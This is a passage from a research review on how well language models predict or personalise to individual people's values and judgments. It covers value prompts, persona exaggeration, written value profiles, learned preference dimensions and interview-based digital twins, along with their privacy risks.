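Because the correlations average zero, this variance is also the average squared correlation. A single value score therefore explains only about 1% of the differences in how people rate a typical reply. If the ten scores were unrelated, they would together explain about 12%, but they overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. These figures are low partly because the short questionnaire has low reliability, and some of the questions may hardly involve values.

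Raters' values did help predict their ratings, though. Song and colleagues split the raters into five groups, used four to work out which replies went with which values, and tested the result on the fifth. People in the fifth group gave higher ratings to replies that fitted their own value profiles. This result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the p-value doesn't measure how strong the relationship is.

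Han and colleagues also found that a reply written to express a value may not appeal to people who hold it. They first had GPT-4o write replies that each targeted a particular value, but only 11% aligned with the intended value when people rated them. The strict test explains part of the shortfall, since a reply with a true correlation of exactly 0.30 would pass only about half the time. Even so, the result suggests that the values a personalised reply seems to express may not show whom it will appeal to.

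### Steering replies towards a user's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested steering. They wanted a model's replies to express a user's priorities, not to predict the user's choices. They collected value profiles from 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire and chose 152 that were as different from one another as possible. They had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict.

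Since few values matter in any one dilemma, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to rate how relevant each value was, and then calculated

$$s_v = u_v r_v$$

where $u_v$ is the user's centred score on value $v$ and $r_v$ is its relevance (0, 0.5 or 1). The prompt named the two values with the highest results, along with up to two relevant values that the user considers unimportant. For the hospital clerk, Maria's two values would probably be caring for people close to her and following rules. The model would then know what matters to her, but the two values favour opposite advice.

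Another language model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The table shows the average rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities.

| Information about the user in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| All nineteen values | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Selected values only | 0.37 | 0.35 |

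Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile, and demographics made almost no difference. Combining the selected values with extra training for each value raised the correlation for Llama to 0.52. The correlations might be lower for ordinary users, since the researchers chose unusually distinct profiles.

Human readers noticed much less of a change. When 51 people rated replies from 1 to 6 for how strongly they expressed particular values, the selected values averaged 4.44 in ordinary replies and 4.62 in personalised ones. The difference was statistically significant but small. (This comparison covered prompting only, so the extra training may have had a more visible effect.)

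The study did not test whether the 152 people agreed with the advice written for them. Han and colleagues' results suggest that people may not agree with a reply even when it clearly expresses the right values.

### Simulating a population with value prompts

Yehudai and colleagues tested whether language models given value prompts show the same links between values and behaviour as people do. They gave seven models ten prompts, one for each basic value, and ran each prompt 100 times. The models completed a values questionnaire and five others, on topics such as donating to charity and everyday behaviour. The main analysis of behaviour included each prompt in proportion to how many people hold that value as their dominant one. Answers given without a value prompt represented the roughly half of people who have no dominant value.

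The researchers then correlated each value with each behaviour, separately for humans and models, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of results. Averaged over the models, this correlation was 0.78 for a charity game, 0.73 for everyday behaviour, 0.64 for personality, 0.45 for choice of charitable cause and 0.39 for general helpfulness. The models reproduced much of the human pattern, at least in questionnaire answers.

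This measure captures the pattern of the correlations between values and behaviour but not their strength. If three values correlate with a behaviour at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in people, and at 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 in a simulated population, the agreement is a perfect 1. Yet each value would explain at most about 2% of the variation in behaviour among people, while one of them would explain 81% in the simulation. A simulation can therefore score well on this measure and still predict individuals very poorly. The study did not compare any simulated person with a real one.

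The researchers also replaced the value description with a values questionnaire that a model had filled in. Average agreement for behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42, although four of the seven models did about as well as before. Some models seem to need a plain statement of what matters to a person, which fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's finding that a few relevant values worked better than a full profile.

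### Preferences that share a personality trait

Another approach is to show the model some of the user's earlier preferences and let it work out what they have in common. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Big Five personality traits. After seeing a user's preferences on unrelated topics, a model had to choose which of four options the user would prefer. For example, a dislike of small talk might help it guess which weekend class the user would enjoy.

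| Earlier preferences shown to the model | Correct answers, existing benchmark | Correct answers, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 26% |
| From a mixture of traits | 68% | 29% |
| All from the relevant trait | 83% | 63% |
| Relevant trait, plus mismatched preferences | 73% | 62% |

Preferences that shared the relevant trait helped a lot, but the users were not real. Zhao and colleagues built each example in the new dataset around a trait, so the trait was bound to help predict the correct answer. Real people may be outgoing at work and shy at parties, and their preferences also depend on money, habit and taste.

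A real user's history also lacks labels showing which preferences reflect which trait. When the system had to find the useful preferences itself, 30% of its answers were correct with a standard search and 43% with a search trained to recognise personality, still far below the 63% in the table. The study supports choosing relevant information carefully, but it doesn't estimate how well traits or values predict a real user's choices.

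### Exaggerated differences between groups

Personas can shift a model's answers in the same direction as human group differences, but by too much. Song and colleagues gave seven models personas based on gender, age, politics or education, and compared the changes in their Schwartz scores with real differences between groups in Europe. On a 40-item questionnaire, the changes matched the direction of the human differences in 62 of 80 comparisons. But they were three to three and a half times as large, relative to the spread of scores within a profile.

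When Song and colleagues instead measured how likely the models were to produce each of the replies in Han and colleagues' dataset, the personas moved the value scores in the right direction in only 40 of 80 comparisons, no better than chance. One explanation is that models can easily tell which value a questionnaire item measures, and so give the answer that fits the persona. However, they could rarely tell which values went with a reply. A developer who checked a persona only with a questionnaire might therefore be too confident about how the model would behave in conversation.

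The replies may explain some of this failure. If around two in five of the value tags are chance results, even perfect imitation of the groups would be hard to detect with this measure. But the tags are not all noise, since they helped predict the ratings of held-out people.

Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o exaggerated some group differences and got others wrong when it took on personas and rated the same replies. Left-wing personas scored 0.74 points higher on hedonism than right-wing ones, compared with a difference of 0.03 among Europeans. Male personas scored 0.58 points higher on tradition than female ones, whereas European women score slightly higher than men. The sizes of these differences are not strictly comparable, because the model rated replies while the Europeans filled in a questionnaire, but that could hardly explain why the gender difference was reversed.

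Exaggeration can make a persona worse than useless for predicting individuals. Suppose a persona explains a share $R^2$ of the differences between people, and the model multiplies the true differences between groups by $a$. Its squared error, compared with predicting the overall average for everyone, is

$$1 - R^2 + (a-1)^2R^2$$

| Size of predicted group differences | Squared error if the persona explains 10% |
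|---|---|
| Ignored | 100% |
| Correct | 90% |
| Doubled | 100% |
| Tripled | 130% |

Doubling the true differences cancels the benefit of the persona, and tripling them makes predictions worse than they would be without it. The correlation between predictions and answers would be 0.32 in each of the last three rows, so a researcher who reported only correlations would miss the loss of accuracy.

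### Flattened variation within groups

Models can also make members of a group look too alike. Hu and Collier suggest this is one reason personas helped so little, citing earlier research in which models portrayed groups as uniform. The method contributes to the problem because two people with the same persona get the same prompt, so any difference between the model's answers for them is random.

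How much this lack of variation matters depends on what the answers are for. If a persona explains 10% of the variation in people's answers, the best predictions should have a standard deviation only 32% as large as that of the real answers ($\sqrt{0.10}$), because the persona provides no information about the remaining differences. But a researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs the full range of opinions, including the unusual ones.

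Random variation can restore that range, but it makes individual predictions worse. Suppose a model draws each answer at random from the correct distribution for the person's group. The model's and the person's answers then vary independently around the group's average, so the expected squared error is $2(1-R^2)$ times the error from predicting the overall average for everyone, or 180% of it when $R^2$ is 10%. A realistic simulation of a population is therefore a poor way to predict its individual members, even if it represents every group perfectly.

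### The case for value prompts

Someone who asks for advice may not want a prediction of what they would have decided anyway. Maria, for example, might want a reply that takes her loyalty to friends seriously and still points out that expired medicine could be dangerous. When the goal is advice, a value prompt has to make the model address what she cares about, and the reply can succeed even if she disagrees with it.

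Value prompts also have an advantage over demographic ones because users can correct a statement about their own values more easily than a stereotype about people their age. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results support using values too, but less strongly than the table suggests, because they scored replies on how well the replies reflected the user's values. This favours any prompt that states those values.

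Developers would not need to personalise every reply. In a sample of 10,000 chatbot requests, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that 25% of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Their system leaves a reply unchanged when no values are relevant, so everyone would get the same answer to a question about converting units.

To test the benefit fairly, researchers could give each person advice based on their own profile and advice based on a stranger's, without saying which is which, and ask which is more helpful. If people preferred the advice based on their own profile, value prompts would be worth using even with a low R². Researchers could test profiles inferred from a person's earlier ratings in the same way.

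However, users who most value power or achievement may benefit less, because the replies matched their priorities less well than those of users who cared most about other people. This is perhaps because developers train models to be helpful and cautious. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice is likely to be more persuasive when it fits a person's values. A company could use Maria's profile to help her think through the clerk's case, or to sell her something by presenting it as a kindness to her friends.

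## Predicting people from their own earlier judgments

Maria and Tom have the same value scores, but they may have disagreed about a similar case before. If Maria once said it was fine to serve food past its date and Tom objected, a researcher who knew this could better guess what each thinks of the expired medicine. Past judgments reflect a person's beliefs as well as their values, so some researchers skip the questionnaire and use a person's earlier answers to infer what distinguishes them from others.

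### Writing a profile from past ratings

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to predict how a rater will answer a new question. The first reads some of the rater's earlier answers and writes a bulleted list of values and beliefs that might explain them. The second reads this list, called a value profile, together with the new question and gives a probability for each possible answer.

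The researchers trained only the second model, on half of the raters, and tested it on the other half. They left the first model untrained partly to keep the profiles readable, since training both together might produce wording that only the models could use. For each rater, they randomly chose some answers for writing the profile and kept the rest for testing predictions.

They measured the result as usable information, the drop in prediction loss compared with knowing nothing about the rater:

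$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x, g)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer the person gave, and $g$ is the information about the person, such as a profile. The first probability comes from a model trained without information about raters, and the second from a model trained with it. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms.

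Suppose Maria answers two yes-or-no questions, and a model that knows nothing about her gives each answer a probability of 50%. Given her profile, the model assigns 80% to her actual answer on the first question but only 40% on the second. Its log loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22 on the first question and rises to 0.92 on the second. The average falls to 0.57, so the profile contains about 0.12 nats of usable information per question. A better model might extract more from the same profile.

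### What the past ratings added

The table shows accuracy on held-out answers in the four largest datasets, with usable information in parentheses. In the last column, the second model receives up to 32 of the rater's past answers (16 for toxicity) instead of a profile.

| Judgments | No information | Demographics | Written profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, US | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
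| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| Toxicity | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| Moral judgments | 59.2% | Not available | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |

Past ratings predicted best on all four. Written profiles kept 71% to 94% of the ratings' usable information. Demographics added almost nothing except on political opinions, where they predicted better than the profiles. Most of that predictive value came from people's politics. Ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, while region and citizenship provided none.

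Each "rater" in the moral judgments dataset is a value, a right or a duty rather than a person, and its ratings are the verdicts that go with it. That row is therefore less relevant to predicting Maria than it looks. A single value should be much more consistent than a person who holds many, which may be why the predictions were so good. The raters in the other three rows are people, and their past ratings improved accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points and reduced the loss by about 15%. Nobody reported how consistently these people answer the same question twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss any predictor could remove.

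The figure of over 70% also makes the profiles sound more efficient than they were. A profile was about as useful as eight past answers for predicting political opinions, and as four to eight for hate speech and toxicity. Yet the first model could use every answer set aside for it, usually over a hundred for toxicity. The quality of the writing also matters, since profiles by two smaller models made toxicity predictions worse than having no information at all.

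Sorensen and colleagues did not test Schwartz or moral foundations scores, so their results can't show that written profiles predict better than a questionnaire. Such a comparison would also need care, because the profiles came from the same kind of ratings they had to predict, and some of their content has little to do with values. One toxicity profile includes "Inconsistency in applying standards" and a focus on the last turn of the conversation. These rating habits help predict other toxicity ratings, but probably not what someone thinks of the hospital clerk. Poole and Jahanbakhsh object to relying on past behaviour for much the same reason. Sorensen and colleagues did not test whether a profile written from one kind of judgment helps predict another.

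### Whether a few types are enough

If most disagreement follows a few patterns, a handful of profiles should predict nearly as well as one for each person. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the written profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's answers when each rater got the best-fitting one. They then used new raters' earlier ratings to assign each of them to one of these profiles. The table shows how much of the usable information in past ratings each version kept.

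| Judgments | Two clusters | Four clusters | Eight clusters | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Political opinions | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgments | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

(The paper's text gives 51% rather than 56% for two clusters on political opinions.)

For toxicity and political opinions, eight shared profiles did at least as well as individual ones. Shared profiles can do better because an individual profile may contain wrong guesses, while the second model gets enough examples of each shared profile to learn how people in that cluster answer. The two toxicity clusters differ mainly in overall sensitivity to offensive language, so they capture harshness more than the person-by-case interaction. The two political clusters largely separate liberals from conservatives.

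This is decent evidence that the predictable part of these disagreements is low-dimensional, but that part is small. The percentages are shares of what past ratings could predict, which was only about 16% of the loss for both subjects. A method that relies on a person's other opinions will mostly miss the idiosyncratic preferences that Lauderdale and colleagues found, however many clusters it uses.

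The weaker results for hate speech may be due to the method, since the dataset has only about two ratings per comment and 100 random profiles may not include the most useful ones. Or people's reasons for objecting to hate speech may vary independently. The cluster descriptions for this dataset include traits such as tolerance of profanity, discomfort with stereotyping and acceptance of strong opinions. If those three traits were independent and each were either present or absent, they would produce eight kinds of people. Ten such traits would produce 1,024 kinds, which ten scores could describe exactly but eight clusters could not. So poor clustering doesn't imply that disagreement has many dimensions, and it is not evidence against a typology that uses scores. For the moral judgments, the search had to cover about 4,500 different values with 100 candidates, so it was likely to fail.

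### Dimensions learned from choices

Other researchers let a computer find the dimensions. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with a reward model, which scores chatbot replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. It represents each reply $y$ to a request $x$ as a long list of numbers, $e(x,y)$. The score that person $i$ gives the reply is

$$r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_i$$

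where the columns of $V$ are a few dimensions of preference that everyone shares, and $w_i$ is a short list of the person's weights on them. The larger the difference between two replies' scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher one. Like a questionnaire profile, $w_i$ describes a person by a few numbers, but the dimensions come from people's choices and have no names. Once $V$ is fixed, a new user needs only a few comparisons to get a set of weights, at least in principle.

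*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar model that starts by factoring a table of users' choices between pairs of replies. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also builds on the idea that a few dimensions can capture how people's preferences differ.

The evidence for the idea has since weakened. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted preferred replies as ordinary text and rejected ones as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model without personalisation.

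They then split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_i = \bar{w} + \delta_i$$

On a dataset of 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part alone improved on the original reward model by about 3 percentage points. The personal part added less than 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It didn't help even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. On a second dataset (PRISM), a model fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a model fitted to another user.

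To check that the method could detect personal preferences, the researchers added strong artificial ones to PRISM, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have detected real differences of that size, but it might have missed weaker ones and would have missed any that the reward model's numbers don't represent. Sorensen and colleagues applied a different method to PRISM and found that using up to eight of a person's past choices raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 58.0%, well within the margin of error. People may mostly agree about which chatbot replies are good, or they may choose too inconsistently for their past choices to help much with prediction.

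### Predicting answers to a values survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust and other topics. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models could predict some of a person's answers from up to 200 of their others. The test used answers from 800 people, once with the full range of answer options and once with similar options merged.

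| Method | Accuracy, merged options | Accuracy, full options |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer worldwide | 65% | 49% |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's answers | 63% | 36% |
| Majority vote of the most similar respondents | 74% | 59% |
| Small language model trained on other people's answers | 75% | 61% |

Given 200 of a person's earlier answers, GPT-4o did worse than a majority vote, which gives everybody the same prediction. Two other methods used those answers to beat the majority vote by about 10 percentage points, so the answers did contain useful information. GPT-4o apparently lacked information about how common each answer was and which answers tend to go together. Training a small model fixed this and required only 1,600 people per question, while the majority vote drew on about 92,000.

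*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) similarly reports that four language models simulating respondents to the same survey were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a simple demographic predictor. Neither study measures how often people repeat their own answers, so there is no noise ceiling to compare the 75% with.

### Simulations from interviews and long surveys

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did measure it. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. Participants then answered 150 scored questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, completed a personality questionnaire, and played several economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

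The researchers gave a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, different information about each person and had it answer the survey as that person would. They removed the question it had to predict and 27 survey questions that closely matched an interview question. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency each method closed.

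| Information about the person | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 79% |
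| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

These are some of the best results for predicting individuals, but the noise ceiling is somewhat higher than the retest figure, because both of a person's answers contain noise. If every question had two options and everyone were equally consistent, 79.5% agreement would mean that people gave their usual answer about 88% of the time. Measured against 88%, the interview and survey together closed just under half of the gap.

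Some of the success also came from finding answers in the interviews rather than understanding the person. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and provided a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Many survey questions are about work, religion or family, where a person's circumstances reveal the answer. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

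The economic games were a harder test because participants could earn money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average errors were between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 from predicting that everyone would make the average choice. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only 0.21. A two-hour interview therefore didn't help predict how generous someone would be, even though people were fairly consistent. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

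Even accurate simulations made people look more ideologically consistent than they were. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 in simulations using both the interview and the survey, and 0.57 in those using demographics. When the model lacks information about a person's opinion, it seems to default to the one typical of their politics, which removes some of the idiosyncratic opinions that make people hard to predict.

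Such simulations of real people are often called digital twins, and other researchers have found them less successful. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which the twins failed to replicate the views of the people they modelled. Several of Park's team have a financial interest in companies that simulate people with AI, though they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

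### Data, privacy and readability

A two-hour interview is too much to ask of most chatbot users, and participants received $60 for it and the first round of surveys. But when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and it was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries of the full interview. The paragraph that participants wrote about themselves helped very little by comparison, so people's self-descriptions may leave out most of what would help to predict them. A few ratings may be enough for a narrow subject, since eight political opinions provided about three quarters as much usable information as 32.

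Personalisation can reduce accuracy when there is too little data. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights to five comparisons from a new user, accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower than when they treated the user like everybody else, because the weights mostly captured noise. Clusters reduce this risk because the system only has to learn which group a user belongs to. They also reveal less about the individual, which is another reason Sorensen and colleagues give for using them.

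Privacy is a bigger concern here than with a questionnaire, because people know a values questionnaire is about their values but may not expect a company to infer their politics or religion from how they rate a few comments. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems could use such inferences to manipulate people's political views, and that close personalisation could make people less inclined to think for themselves. If Maria's assistant always predicted her verdict and agreed with it, she might never hear Tom's point about the medicine.

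Learned weights are also nearly impossible for users to check. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$V w_i = (VR)(R^{-1}w_i)$$

so the same predictions can come from completely different dimensions and weights, and a high weight on the third dimension means nothing by itself. Naming the dimensions afterwards is unreliable too. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write examples of the same six concepts, and for repetition the resulting directions were partly opposed.

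Written profiles are much easier to check. In one test, a language model correctly matched two profiles to their two sets of predictions 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For example, a profile emphasising individual liberty was paired with the prediction that refusing a vaccine is moral, and one emphasising the collective good with the opposite prediction. The researchers chose profiles whose predictions differed a lot, so profiles with more similar predictions would be harder to match.

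A readable profile can still be wrong, because several values could explain the same ratings and the first model's choice among them is a guess. Users could correct the profile, but this might make the predictions less accurate. Suppose Maria deletes "bends rules for friends" from her profile because she isn't proud of it. Her next judgment may well favour a friend anyway. A developer who wants to predict her judgments would keep the line, while one who wants to give advice she would endorse has a good reason to let her remove it.
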